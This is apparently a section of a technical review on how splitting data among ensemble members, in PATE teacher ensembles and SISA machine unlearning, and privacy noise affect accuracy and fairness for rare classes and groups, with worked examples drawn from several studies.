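### Retests on medical images

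Rystrøm and colleagues point out two further difficulties in medicine. The program must know each patient's group, which an image does not record, and choosing reliable thresholds requires holding back a lot of data, but small groups have too little data for that. When they tested an ordinary ensemble on eye scans for glaucoma, with patients grouped by race, recall differed between groups by more than 11 percentage points with Hardt's thresholds and by about 6 without them.

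Their results for plain ensembles were more encouraging. On two sets of skin images, they measured the best accuracy each method could reach while meeting a minimum recall in every group, averaged over minimums from 50% to 100%. On Fitzpatrick17k, where the groups are skin tones, a single network scored 51.3%, an ordinary ensemble 57.0%, and an ensemble with Hardt's thresholds 58.9%. On HAM10000, where the groups are ages, a single network scored 65.7% and both kinds of ensemble scored between 69% and 70%. Combining classifiers therefore gave higher accuracy while protecting the worst-served group, even with few examples.

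The ensemble deserves only part of the credit, because Rystrøm and colleagues also repeated images from the smaller groups when training both single networks and ensembles. They took this step from *Fairness of Deep Ensembles* (Claucich, Hooker and colleagues, 2025), which examines how a group's scarcity interacts with the difficulty of its cases. Scarcity and difficulty need separate treatment, since the classes that gained most in Ko and colleagues' experiments were difficult but not scarce.

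### Gaps that depend on one training run

The puzzling baseline for blond men raises the wider problem that a gap measured on one model may be partly an accident of training. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 simple statistical models on different random samples of COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. All 100 models predicted that one person would reoffend. They split evenly on another person, whose prediction therefore depended entirely on which model was used.

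Cooper and colleagues measure this with self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same training process agree about a person:

self-consistency = 1 − 2 · B₀ · B₁ / (B · (B − 1))

Here B is the number of models, and B₀ and B₁ are the numbers of models that predict each of the two labels. The formula gives 1 for the first person and 0.495 for the second. For any one person, self-consistency is one minus the churn.

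They then trained 101 random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees. On COMPAS, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter it was about 0.5. The distribution was almost the same for both racial groups, and the average differences in error rates were small. On Old Adult, an income dataset, predictions were more arbitrary for men than for women. After accounting for arbitrariness, Cooper and colleagues found that most standard fairness datasets were close to fair before any correction. An ensemble that seems to remove a gap may therefore only have replaced a model whose gap was unusually large by chance with a typical one.

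Bagging trains models on random samples of one dataset and combines their votes, which makes most predictions more stable. If 60% of models give a person a certain label, two single models agree 52% of the time, but two separate votes of 101 models each agree about 96% of the time. If the models split evenly, two such votes agree only half the time, however many models take part. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) therefore finds that bagging alone cannot overcome arbitrariness.

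Cooper and colleagues therefore let the ensemble withhold a decision when self-consistency is low, as the later version of PATE withholds a label when no digit clearly leads the vote. This improved consistency and accuracy on the cases it did decide, partly because the ensemble would often have been wrong on the others. Someone still has to decide the withheld cases, and a group with more arbitrary predictions will have more of them.

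### Trees and mixed ensembles

Ensembles of simpler models provide further evidence that disagreement and fairness do not always go together. Gohar, Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning*, collected 168 ensembles, mostly from Kaggle, a website where programmers share models. The ensembles predicted income, credit risk, bank customers' decisions and survival on the Titanic.

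An ensemble of nine different models for assessing credit applicants favoured men, with a statistical parity difference of 0.203. Removing two of the models reduced this by 27%, to 0.148, even though each was fair when Gohar and colleagues tested it alone. This matches the theoretical result that an ensemble of fair models can be unfair.

How the models were combined also mattered. One income ensemble averaged the probabilities of four models, including a decision tree that only ever gave a probability of 0 or 1. The tree was less fair than the other three models, and its extreme values let it dominate the average. Replacing averaging with a majority vote halved the statistical parity difference, from 0.14 to 0.07, but reduced accuracy from 83% to 81%. In another ensemble, averaging was fairer.

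Shallow trees, which apply only a few splits to each person's data, were often less fair than deep ones. In the Titanic data, sex is the most informative feature, so a tree with only two levels of splits relies heavily on it. If every tree does so, the ensemble does too. However, the Titanic data is an awkward test of fairness. About 74% of the women in it survived, compared with 19% of the men, so even a perfectly accurate model would have a statistical parity difference of 0.55.

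Gohar and colleagues also tested whether more randomness makes an ensemble fairer. A random forest builds each tree from a random selection of features and looks for the best place to divide the data. A variant called Extra Trees picks candidate dividing points at random, which makes the trees more varied. The more random ensembles were more biased on three of the four datasets and no different on the fourth.

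## What happens when each teacher sees too few minority examples?

Ko and colleagues' ensembles lost accuracy when each network was trained on only part of the data, and a teacher ensemble depends on splitting the data this way. Each extra teacher adds a vote but leaves every teacher with fewer examples, and classes that are already rare are the first to have too few.

### Images per teacher

Uniyal and colleagues tried ensembles of 1, 10, 50, 100 and 250 teachers. For their MNIST data, the table shows the average number of images per teacher and the probability that a given teacher gets no 8s if each image goes to a random shard.

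| Teachers | 8s per teacher | Images of each other digit | Chance of no 8s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 5,000 | 0% |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | almost 0% |
| 50 | 10 | 100 | 0.004% |
| 100 | 5 | 50 | 0.7% |
| 250 | 2 | 20 | 13.5% |

The last figure is (1 − 1/250)^500. Of 250 teachers, about 34 would have no 8s, and about 68 would have only one. Even with 50 teachers, where the average is ten 8s each, about three would have five or fewer by chance.

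Every row has ten images of each common digit for every 8, so dividing the data does not make the 8 relatively rarer. It does make the existing imbalance more harmful. A classifier that estimates probabilities well has to weigh how an image looks against how common each digit is. For an image that could be an 8 or a 3, Bayes' rule gives

odds of 8 against 3 = (1/10) × (how many times better the image fits an 8 than a 3)

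The classifier should output 8 only if the image fits an 8 more than ten times as well as any other digit. With 500 examples, a network can learn what sets 8s apart, and most 8s will pass this test easily. With two examples, it cannot distinguish features of 8s in general from features of those two drawings. The evidence from the image is then too weak to overcome the tenfold handicap, so the teacher almost never outputs 8.

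*A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (2017) tried to separate the effect of imbalance from that of having fewer examples. Oversampling, which repeats the rare images until all classes are equally common, improved performance in almost every case, so imbalance is harmful in itself. But the oversampled networks still did worse than a network trained on the complete dataset. The paper presents this as evidence that imbalance matters, though the missing images are at least as likely a cause, because repeating an image adds no new shapes. Sharding gives each teacher fewer minority images without changing the imbalance between classes.

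### What a vote cannot restore

A simplified digit classifier shows how much a vote can recover. Suppose it identifies 8s by one feature, the size of the gap in the upper loop, and all gap sizes from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Each teacher accepts an image as an 8 if the gap is no wider than the widest among the 8s in that teacher's shard. With n examples, the widest gap averages n/(n + 1), so teachers recognise that share of new 8s on average.

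A majority vote accepts a gap of size x if more than half of the teachers have seen a wider one. The chance that a teacher has seen one is 1 − xⁿ, so a large ensemble accepts gaps up to about 0.5^(1/n). The next table assumes every teacher gets an equal share of the five hundred 8s.

| Teachers | 8s per teacher | 8s recognised by the average teacher | 8s recognised by the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
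| 1 | 500 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 50 | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| 50 | 10 | 90.9% | 93.0% |
| 100 | 5 | 83.3% | 86.8% |
| 250 | 2 | 66.7% | 70.5% |

Every vote does better than its average member but worse than one teacher trained on all the data. The drawing that allowed the single teacher to accept 99.8% of 8s is still in the 250 shards, but only one teacher was trained on it, and the others outvote that teacher. Because voting discards what only a few teachers have learned, it works poorly for a class with many unusual examples.

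Many statistical methods follow a similar pattern. With n examples, their systematic error is about b/n and their variance about v/n, where b and v are constants that depend on the task. If k members share N examples equally and the ensemble averages their results, then

expected squared error ≈ (b · k/N)² + v/N

The variance term, v/N, is the same as for one model trained on all N examples, so averaging removes all the extra variance that sharding causes. The bias term grows with the square of the number of members because the members all err in the same direction. This agrees with Wood and colleagues' result that an ensemble of similar members has their average bias.

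If b² and v are equal, the bias term overtakes the variance term when k exceeds the square root of N. This happens at about 22 teachers for 500 images of the digit 8, and at about 71 for 5,000 images of a common digit. The constants for a neural network are unknown, so these figures do not predict the best ensemble size. They suggest, however, that a digit with ten times the data can tolerate about three times as many teachers. Between the two thresholds, adding teachers does little harm to common digits but a lot to the rare one.

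A vote can also fail suddenly as each teacher's share of minority examples gradually shrinks. Suppose a teacher can recognise 8s only if it has at least five examples of them. About 97% of teachers would have enough in an ensemble of 50, 56% in an ensemble of 100 and 5% in an ensemble of 250. The correct label would win easily with 50 teachers and narrowly with 100, but would almost never win with 250.

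### From 1 teacher to 250

Uniyal and colleagues found broadly this pattern. A single teacher did poorly. Ten teachers gave the best accuracy and, in the researchers' view, the fairest outcome. With 50 teachers, overall accuracy fell and the accuracy gap between the 8 and the other digits widened. Accuracy on the 8 was close to 0% with 250 teachers on MNIST and with 100 on SVHN. The researchers conclude that the number of teachers has a "sweet spot".

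The main comparison between PATE and DP-SGD used 50 teachers, which is more than PATE's best ensemble size. Using ten teachers might have increased PATE's lead over DP-SGD.

Privacy noise can explain the improvement from one teacher to ten, even if the ten teachers are identical, so the improvement is not clear evidence for the diversity hypothesis. With one teacher, the label it chooses leads the other nine labels by one vote. If each label's count receives Laplace noise with an average size of one vote, the teacher's label wins only about a quarter of the time. When ten teachers all agree, their label leads by ten votes and wins about 99.9% of the time under the same noise.

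Before the noise was added, the single teacher probably recognized 8s well, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's ordinary network did with the same number of images. The simplified reader above suggests that, without noise, ten teachers would do slightly worse than one.

The decline from ten teachers to 250 is easier to interpret. With more teachers voting, noise of a given size is less likely to change the result, so the ensemble should have recognized 8s more reliably if most teachers could still read them. Instead, it became almost unable to recognize them, which suggests that the teachers had too few examples.

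The MNIST teachers could probably still read most digits, although Uniyal and colleagues write that the shards became so small that the teachers did not train. In their experiment, each of the 250 teachers had 20 images of each common digit and only two images of the digit 8. In the original PATE experiment, each of the 250 teachers had about 24 images of each digit, and their noisy vote was right 93% of the time.

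The number of images a teacher needs to learn a minority class depends on the dataset. With 100 teachers on SVHN, each had about 25 images of the 8 and 50 of every other digit. Accuracy on the 8 was close to zero, even though these teachers had more minority images and a better ratio than those in the 50-teacher MNIST ensemble, which had 10 images of the minority digit and 100 of every other digit. Photographs of house numbers vary in colour, lighting and typeface, so a network needs more of them to learn a digit. The SVHN network was also larger, which may have made small shards harder to learn from. In the main SVHN experiment, accuracy on the 8 was already below 5% with 50 teachers, so the failure probably began with far fewer than 100.

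### Voting without privacy noise

Research on deleting data provides a test without noise. Under European and Californian privacy laws, people can ask a company to erase their data, but a trained model may have memorised some of it. Retraining the model from scratch without that person's records removes every trace but takes a lot of computation. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method that takes less, called SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated) training. Papernot, who helped invent PATE, was a co-author.

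SISA divides the data into separate shards, trains one model on each and combines the models' outputs, in the simplest version by majority vote. To delete a record, the owner retrains only the model whose shard contained it. SISA also splits each shard into slices and adds them to training one at a time, saving a copy of the model before each new slice. Retraining can then start from the copy saved just before the deleted record was added. Slicing affects the order of training, but each finished model has still been trained on its whole shard, so only sharding reduces the number of examples each model is trained on.

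Bourtoule and colleagues split the training data into 20 shards of 50 slices each. Deleting records was then 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast on SVHN. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on both. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, deletion was only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of images whose correct class was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points.

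ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs per class, so splitting them into 20 shards leaves each model with about 65 per class. That is roughly how many examples of the digit 8 each of the ten teachers had, and the ImageNet task is much harder. Accuracy drops sharply even though no class is a minority. When Bourtoule and colleagues used transfer learning, in which every model starts from a network already trained on other images, the drop shrank to about 2 points. The data were still split into shards and the ensemble still combined separate models, so the original drop came mostly from each model having too little training data.

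The small accuracy loss on Purchase and SVHN is an average over all classes, so it could hide a much larger loss on a rare one. The owner also has a reason to keep adding shards, since smaller shards take less computation to retrain. In PATE, the reason to add teachers is that noise affects the result less when there are more votes. In both cases, splitting the data further first harms the class with the fewest examples.

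*SAFE Machine Unlearning With Shard Graphs* (2023) gives further evidence that isolating shards reduces accuracy. In its method, a shard's model can also use information from other shards. Accuracy rises significantly, though deletion takes modestly more computation because one record now affects several models.

### Rare classes in SISA

In *No Matter How You Slice It*, Koch and Soll (2023) examined SISA on unbalanced datasets and concluded that it comes "at the expense of minority classes". *Fair Machine Unlearning* (2023) cites their work as evidence that sharding threatens fairness as well as accuracy.

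Lecture slides on medical imaging, *Bias, Fairness and Unlearning in Artificial Intelligence*, make the same criticism. They state that SISA performs much worse on under-represented classes however the data are sliced, and that the usual techniques for unbalanced data do not transfer well to it. Their claim that random sharding amplifies the imbalance is not true on average, because each shard has the same expected class ratio as the full dataset, though chance will make some small shards more unbalanced.

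The slides describe a modified method, SISA++, that replaces the simple vote with one of six other rules. One rule weights each model by its F-measure on each class, so a model that identifies a rare class well has more influence on predictions of that class. Another uses the most confident model's prediction. With five shards of three slices each, SISA++ scored 0.80 on the skin images of HAM10000, where some classes make up less than 5% of the examples, while the baseline scored 0.85. On OrganMNIST, the most balanced of the datasets, both scored 0.99.

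These scores are F-measures that weight each class by its size, so the rarest skin diseases barely affect them. Some of the new rules improved precision on minority classes, but that does not necessarily mean they improved recall. This is also a mild test of scarcity, because there were only five shards and the networks had already trained on ImageNet.

### Protected groups in SISA

Studies of protected groups have less consistent results. In *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) compared SISA with a single network on three datasets. The task is to predict income in Adult (48,842 people), who will open a deposit account in Bank (45,211), and reoffending in COMPAS (7,215). They used 5, 10, 15 and 20 shards, with one or five slices in each, and measured fairness by age for Bank and by sex and race for the other two.

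One of the four measures was disparate impact, which is the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the advantaged group's, so that 1 means equal rates. On Adult, adding shards brought it closer to 1 for race but further from 1 for sex. It also moved closer to 1 for age in Bank and further from 1 for sex in COMPAS. The other measures had no consistent trend either, and the number of slices made no noticeable difference. Accuracy fell by less than 10% on Adult and Bank and did not visibly change on COMPAS.

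In *FairSISA*, Kadhe, Halimi and colleagues (2023) trained three small language models, BERT, GPT2 and DistilGPT2, to classify social media posts as toxic or normal. They used about 20,000 posts from HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, and trained with 1, 3, 5 and 7 shards. They compared posts that mention religion with posts that do not, and did the same for race. They measured fairness by equalised odds, which requires equal true-positive and false-positive rates across groups.

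Accuracy generally fell as the number of shards rose, while the fairness gap moved up and down. In some cases the gap was clearly wider than with one model. For example, three shards consistently widened BERT's gap for religion, and sharding widened DistilGPT2's gap for race. Kadhe and colleagues averaged five runs of each model, so chance in a single run probably doesn't explain these results. They conclude only that SISA can reduce fairness, not that it usually does.

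Kadhe and colleagues also cite Zhang and colleagues as showing that unlearning can increase disparity. Some of the individual comparisons do show that, but overall, Zhang and colleagues found that SISA had no significant effect on fairness at initial training.

The studies of groups and the work on rare classes need not contradict each other, because the groups were seldom scarce. Splitting Adult into 20 shards still gives each model almost 2,000 people, and splitting HateXplain into seven gives each nearly 3,000 posts before any are set aside for testing. The rarer label in Bank came closest to being scarce. Zhang and colleagues count only 963 people with it, or about 39 per model with 20 shards, and they blame this imbalance for the large swings in fairness on that dataset.

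A model can also learn about one group from another. If higher education predicts a high income for both men and women, a teacher with few women in its shard can learn the pattern from the men. If the digit 8 is rare instead, images of 3s and 5s can teach a network about strokes and curves, but not which combination of them makes an 8. For this reason alone, sharding should harm a rare class more than an equally rare group, unless the group follows different patterns from everyone else.

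The measures differ as well. A rare class suffers when recall falls, whereas disparate impact ignores whether the favourable labels were correct.

### FairSISA's correction

To narrow the gaps, Kadhe and colleagues adapted Hardt's method to use labels instead of probability thresholds. Suppose a model flags 80% of toxic posts that mention religion and 16% of normal ones, compared with 70% and 14% for other posts. Randomly removing one in eight flags from posts that mention religion would make the rates 70% and 14% for both groups. This closes the gap, but the model now finds fewer of the toxic posts that mention religion and no more of the others.

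They tried three ways of applying this to an ensemble. One takes the majority vote and then corrects the result. Another corrects each model first and then takes the vote. The third, called ensemble post-processing, replaces the vote altogether. For every possible pattern of outputs, such as "toxic, normal, toxic" from three models, and for each group, it sets a probability of calling the post toxic. The ensemble's true-positive rate in group a is then

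sum over all patterns y of Pr(y | toxic, a) · p(y, a)

where Pr(y | toxic, a) is how often toxic posts in that group produce pattern y, and p(y, a) is the probability to be chosen. The false-positive rate has the same form, and so does the overall error rate. All three are weighted sums of the unknown probabilities, so finding the most accurate settings that satisfy equalised odds is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve reliably. Kadhe and colleagues proved that the result is the most accurate fair predictor that can be built from the models' labels and the group.

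Unlike a majority vote, this method can choose an answer that only a minority of the models give. If only one of three models recognises insults against a religion, the program can learn to use that model's answer whenever the other two disagree with it. It can therefore recover information that a vote would discard, but not information that none of the models has learned.

The method sets 2^(S+1) probabilities for S models, which is 16 for three models, 256 for seven, and over two quadrillion for 50 teachers. It also needs enough labelled examples with known groups to estimate how often each pattern occurs.

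In the experiments, correcting each model before the vote generally gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness, and correcting the result of the vote gave the worst. Ensemble post-processing was usually the most accurate, with a moderate fairness gap. It is optimal when the frequency of each pattern is known exactly, so estimation errors may explain why some gap remained on new posts. Correcting each model first has no theoretical guarantee of working as well as it did here.

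### Shards arranged by class or group

All the arithmetic so far assumes that the owner assigns data to shards at random. With SISA, the owner has a reason not to, because if people likely to request deletion are grouped in a few shards, most of the models will never need retraining.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by deleting half of either the advantaged or the disadvantaged group, for each of five combinations of dataset and attribute. When the people likely to be deleted were placed in the same shards, SISA had better disparate impact than both full retraining and another deletion method in nine of the ten cases. The improvement tended to be larger where the groups were more unequal in size.

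They leave the cause to future research. One possibility is that shards with different mixes of people produce models that are biased in different directions. In the theory of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, gaps can offset each other when models differ in this way, which models trained on random shards do not. The result may therefore be the closest sharding experiments have come to the proposed cancellation, though it concerns acceptance rates, not accuracy.

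De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025) found in *Group-robust Machine Unlearning* that a model becomes less accurate for a group when most of the deleted data come from that group. They did not study sharding, but their result shows why a better ratio of favourable outcomes after a deletion is not enough to call the model fair.

Kadhe and colleagues also found that uneven shards can be harmful. They built one balanced shard, with equal numbers of toxic and normal posts that did and did not mention religion, and split the remaining posts at random among two or four other shards. Before any correction, the fairness gap was much larger than with purely random shards. The balanced shard had used up posts from the rarest combination, so the models trained on the other shards had fewer of them and could outvote the one model with enough. Ensemble post-processing, which does not have to follow the majority,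 had the highest accuracy here and a substantially smaller gap.

Newer methods depart further from random shards. *IDSISA* (2026) groups similar images together. When 500 images spread evenly over the ten classes of CIFAR-10 had to be deleted, this grouping reduced the number of affected shards from ten to eight. The reduction was larger when the deleted images belonged to one class. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) records which shard holds each class, and one version also assigns different classes to different slices, so that the owner can remove a whole class by retraining a small part of one model.

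Such layouts could give one teacher plenty of minority examples. If all 500 images of the digit 8 were in one of ten shards, the teacher trained on it would have as many as a single model trained on everything. The other nine teachers would have none and would outvote it on every 8. Concentrating a class therefore helps only if the ensemble stops giving every member an equal vote on every image. *FedShard* (2025) also covers fair deletion, but it examines how evenly the burden falls on the organisations or devices that contribute data, not on classes.

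*Auditable Machine Unlearning for Privacy-Compliant Ransomware Detection* (2026) takes the opposite approach and gives every shard the same mix of classes. It divides 2,000 software samples into 5, 10 or 20 shards and describes ten, with about 200 samples each, as the best balance. An even mix ensures that no model misses a class by chance, but it doesn't add examples. With 100 teachers on the unbalanced MNIST data, every teacher would have exactly five 8s. If five were the minimum needed to learn the digit, all of them could recognise it, compared with 56% under a random split. With 250 teachers, each would have exactly two, so none could recognise it, compared with 5% under a random split.

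## What does privacy noise do to groups on which teachers disagree?

Small shards make teachers less accurate on a rare group and tend to make them disagree about it. In PATE this disagreement also does harm, because noise easily overturns a narrow vote. Tran and Fioretto analysed how this can harm some groups more than others.

### When does noise change the winner?

Suppose 150 teachers choose between two labels, and the program adds separate Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 50 to each count. The difference between the two random numbers has a standard deviation of √2 × 50, or about 71 votes. The losing label wins if this difference exceeds the other label's lead, L. Tran and Fioretto call the chance that noise changes the winner the flipping probability. With two labels it is

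p = 1 − Φ(L / (√2 · σ))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z. Their Theorem 3 covers a unanimous vote, where L equals the number of teachers, k. A unanimous vote of 150 flips about 1.7% of the time, but a vote of 90 to 60, with a lead of only 30, flips about 34% of the time.

| Winner's share of the votes | Flipping probability, 150 teachers | Flipping probability, 250 teachers |
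|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.7% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 60% | 34% | 24% |

If the teachers are unanimous about 90% of one group's records and split 90 to 60 on the rest, noise reverses about 5% of that group's labels. If they split 90 to 60 on half of another group's records, noise reverses about 18%. With more than two labels, Papernot and colleagues get an upper limit on the probability of a reversal by adding up p for each rival label.

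Noise can flip a wrong vote to the correct label. If there are two labels and 90 of 150 teachers misread an image, noise produces the correct label 34% of the time. Noise therefore harms a group only where the vote was mostly right. On a class that most teachers misread, it can raise accuracy, though only by making the labels more random.

### Scarcity and disagreement

*In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) explains why rare groups tend to get narrow votes. A teacher with only a few examples of a group learns the peculiarities of those examples. These differ from shard to shard, so the teachers disagree about new members of the group.

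They tested this on about 41,000 people in the Adult income dataset, of whom about 1% had a PhD. They removed the education columns and trained 250 teachers to predict who earned over $50,000. Each teacher trained on data from about 130 people, including one or two with a PhD. The test set had equal numbers of people with and without a PhD. Of the people on whom fewer than 75% of the teachers agreed, about three quarters had a PhD.

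Scarcity may not be the only reason teachers disagree on PhD holders. Their ages and working hours might be typical of people who earn close to $50,000, and even well-trained teachers would disagree on such cases.

### Excess risk

To isolate the effect of noise, Tran and Fioretto compare two students taught by the same ensemble. One learns from the noisy vote and the other from the vote without noise. The excess risk of a group is

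R(group) = expected loss of the noisy-vote student − loss of the noise-free student

where both losses are for that group, and the expectation is over the random noise. Unfairness, written ξ, is the largest difference in excess risk between any two groups.

In the paper's example, the noise-free student is 90% accurate on group A and 80% accurate on group B, while the noisy-vote student is 70% accurate on both. Noise closes the accuracy gap, but it lowers accuracy by 20 points for group A and only 10 for group B, so ξ is 10 points. The measure shows which group loses more accuracy to privacy noise, which may not be the group with the lower final accuracy.

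### From reversed labels to unequal harm

Noise affects the student by reversing some of its training labels. Tran and Fioretto measure the effect by the model deviation, Δ, which is the distance between the internal numbers, or parameters, of the two students. Their Theorem 2 gives an upper bound on its average:

E[Δ] ≤ (|c| / (m · λ)) · Σ pₓ · ‖Gₓ‖

Here m is the number of public records that the teachers label, pₓ is the flipping probability of record x, and c is a constant that depends on the loss function. ‖Gₓ‖ is the most that record x can pull on the student's parameters, and λ sets the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that keeps the student from following its training labels too closely.

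The proof starts from the noise-free student, whose parameters minimise its loss, so the gradient there is zero. Each reversed label changes the gradient by at most |c| · ‖Gₓ‖ / m. Because of the penalty, the parameters can move a distance Δ only if these changes total at least λ · Δ. Dividing by λ gives a bound on Δ, and averaging over the noise replaces whether each label was reversed with the probability pₓ that it was.

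Records on which teachers disagree contribute most of the sum in this bound. Suppose 150 teachers label 200 records that could all influence the trained model equally. The teachers vote unanimously on 180 records and split 90 to 60 on the other 20. Those 20 records are a tenth of the data but contribute over two thirds of the bound.

Theorem 1 turns the model deviation into a bound on unfairness:

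ξ ≤ 2 · max ‖G_a‖ · E[Δ] + ½ · max β_a · E[Δ²]

For group a, ‖G_a‖ is how steeply the group's loss changes as the parameters move away from those of the noise-free student, and β_a limits how fast that slope can change. Each maximum is over all groups. Because there is only one student, the same parameter shift affects every group, but it can increase the loss more for a group whose loss is steep.

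Both theorems give upper limits on unfairness. They guarantee that unfairness is small when noise barely changes the student, but a high limit does not prove that any group suffers. They also assume a convex loss, in which every local minimum is a global minimum. Neural networks generally do not have such a loss, so Tran and Fioretto also tested the predictions on them.

### Unusual people and borderline cases

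In logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, the pull of a record is its input norm, ‖x‖, which measures how far the person's features, taken together, are from zero. Tran and Fioretto rescaled every feature to have an average of zero, so a large norm means an unusual person.

A larger input norm also raises the upper limit on a person's excess risk. The slope of a person's loss is the student's prediction error times ‖x‖, and β is a quarter of ‖x‖². Suppose the student's prediction is off by 0.3 for two people whose inputs have norms of 2 and 6. Their slopes are 0.6 and 1.8, and their β values are 1 and 9. If Δ averages 0.1 and Δ² averages 0.02, the limit is 0.07 for the first person and 0.27 for the second.

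Tran and Fioretto take this as evidence that unequal group sizes are not the only cause of unfairness, and Fioretto and colleagues write that people often wrongly blame unbalanced data. But group size can still matter through the norm. If a group makes up 10% of the data, its average is nine times as far from the overall average as the average of the other 90%, because the two deviations, weighted by group size, must sum to zero.

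The other important property is how close a record is to the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. Tran and Fioretto measure closeness as one minus the sum of the squared predicted probabilities. For two labels with probabilities of 0.5 each, this is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5, and for probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 it is about 0.1. Teachers tend to split on records near the boundary, so noise reverses more labels in a group with many such records, even if the group is large.

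### Tests on records and faces

The experiments used four datasets of records and one of photographs. The tasks for the records were to predict income, with people grouped by race; whether a bank customer would open a deposit account, grouped by age; the severity of Parkinson's disease, grouped by sex; and default on a loan, grouped by gender. The task for the photographs, from UTKFace, was to predict gender, with faces grouped into nine age ranges.

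Three quarters of each dataset went to the teachers. The student learned from 200 of the remaining examples, and the rest served as the test set. The results are averages over 100 repetitions.

The experiments matched the theory. Records with larger norms tended to have higher excess risk, and borderline records had higher flipping probabilities. Stronger regularisation made the student depend less on its labels, and therefore on the noise in them. This reduced the difference in excess risk between groups but could also make the student less accurate.

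### Do more teachers make PATE fairer?

In these experiments, adding teachers reduced the average flipping probability and the difference in excess risk. This seems to contradict Uniyal and colleagues, whose ensemble of 250 teachers recognised almost no 8s.

The two studies measure different things. Tran and Fioretto compare the noisy-vote student with a noise-free student of the same ensemble. If splitting the data leaves the teachers unable to recognise 8s, both students learn from those teachers, so the comparison doesn't show the defect. Their formal definition even scores both students against the noise-free vote, so a student that copied every mistake in that vote would have no excess risk.

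The next table uses invented accuracies to show how both findings can be true of the same ensemble.

| | 50 teachers, common digits | 50 teachers, digit 8 | 250 teachers, common digits | 250 teachers, digit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all the data | 98% | 90% | 98% | 90% |
| Student of the noise-free vote | 96% | 70% | 93% | 10% |
| Student of the noisy vote | 90% | 55% | 92% | 8% |
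| Loss caused by noise | 6 points | 15 points | 1 point | 2 points |

With 250 teachers, the difference in excess risk falls from 9 points to 1, while the accuracy gap grows from 35 points to 84. Noise adds few errors on the 8s because splitting the data among the teachers has already caused nearly all of them.

In *A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles*, an earlier version of the analysis, Tran, Dinh and colleagues (2021) observe that very large ensembles can reduce the accuracy of students trained with and without noise. They suggest that this happens because each teacher has less data, and they leave the trade-off to future work.

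Adding teachers may not protect a rare group from noise. If agreement on a common group stays at 100% as the ensemble grows from 150 teachers to 250, the probability that noise flips the vote falls from 1.7% to 0.02%. But if the smaller shards reduce agreement on a rare group from 80% to 60%, the probability for that group rises from 10% to 24%. The average probability over all records could still fall, since most records belong to the common group.

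### Training the student on vote shares

Tran and Fioretto propose giving the student each label's share of the votes instead of only the winning label. For a vote of 90 to 60, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4. The program adds noise to the counts before dividing by the number of teachers, and the student's training weights each label by its noisy share.

Without noise, a vote of 90 to 60 always produces the first label. With noise, it produces that label only 66% of the time, so if the first label is coded as 1 and the second as 0, the average result falls from 1 to 0.66. The first label's share of the vote averages 0.6 with or without noise. Noise therefore causes a systematic error when the vote is reduced to a winner, but only random error when the shares are kept. Random error can average out over many records, though it is large on any one record, since the noisy share has a standard deviation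 of 50/150, or 0.33.

In the experiments, students trained on vote shares differed less from their noise-free counterparts, and the groups' excess risks were closer together. Accuracy was similar or better. The method also does not require knowing which group a person belongs to, but it cannot correct an error that most teachers make.

Tran and Fioretto calculate that releasing shares gives up no more privacy than releasing winners, because changing one record can move at most one vote in either case. With 200 records, a σ of 50 and a δ of 1 in 100,000, their formula gives an ε of about 2.

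That calculation counts the same privacy loss for every vote. PATE's usual accounting counts less for votes with a strong consensus, but this reduction doesn't apply to noisy shares. In one experiment by Papernot and colleagues on recognising printed characters, the reduction helped lower ε to 0.84, where a standard calculation would have given 10.14. Releasing shares might therefore require more noise than releasing winners for the same ε.

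Vote counts can also reveal that the person being classified belongs to a minority, as Wang and colleagues showed with the PhD holders.

### Skipping contested records

The later version of PATE produces fewer reversed labels by declining to label some inputs. The program adds noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the highest vote count and checks whether the result reaches a threshold T, which Papernot and colleagues typically set at 60% to 80% of the number of teachers. If it does, the program runs the usual noisy vote with a smaller standard deviation, σ₂. If not, the student discards the example. Declining to label these inputs saves privacy budget and avoids labels that are likely to be wrong, but it can remove the examples from which the student would have learned about a minority.

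On the Adult dataset, Papernot and colleagues used 250 teachers and set the threshold T to 300, σ₁ to 200 and σ₂ to 40. Because T was higher than the number of teachers, even a unanimous vote could pass only if the noise raised its count. Out of 1,000 records with unanimous votes, about 400 would get a label, and noise would almost never reverse it. Out of 1,000 with votes of 150 to 100, only about 230 would get a label, and noise would reverse about 40 of those. A group on which the teachers split this way would therefore have fewer examples and less reliable labels.

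Losing a few examples matters when the public dataset is small. A group that makes up 1% of the population has, on average, two members among 200 public records and a 13% chance of having none, even before the program skips anything. But a wrong label can be worse than no label, so the overall effect on the group depends on how often the vote is right when teachers disagree about its members.

Tran and Fioretto warned that skipping records could bias the sample, but they did not test this. Papernot and colleagues applied the method to a set of 150 printed characters, some of them at least five times as common as others, and left about 1,300 of 12,000 requests unanswered. They had already removed characters with very few examples, and their main results give only overall accuracy, so they show little about the rare characters that remained.

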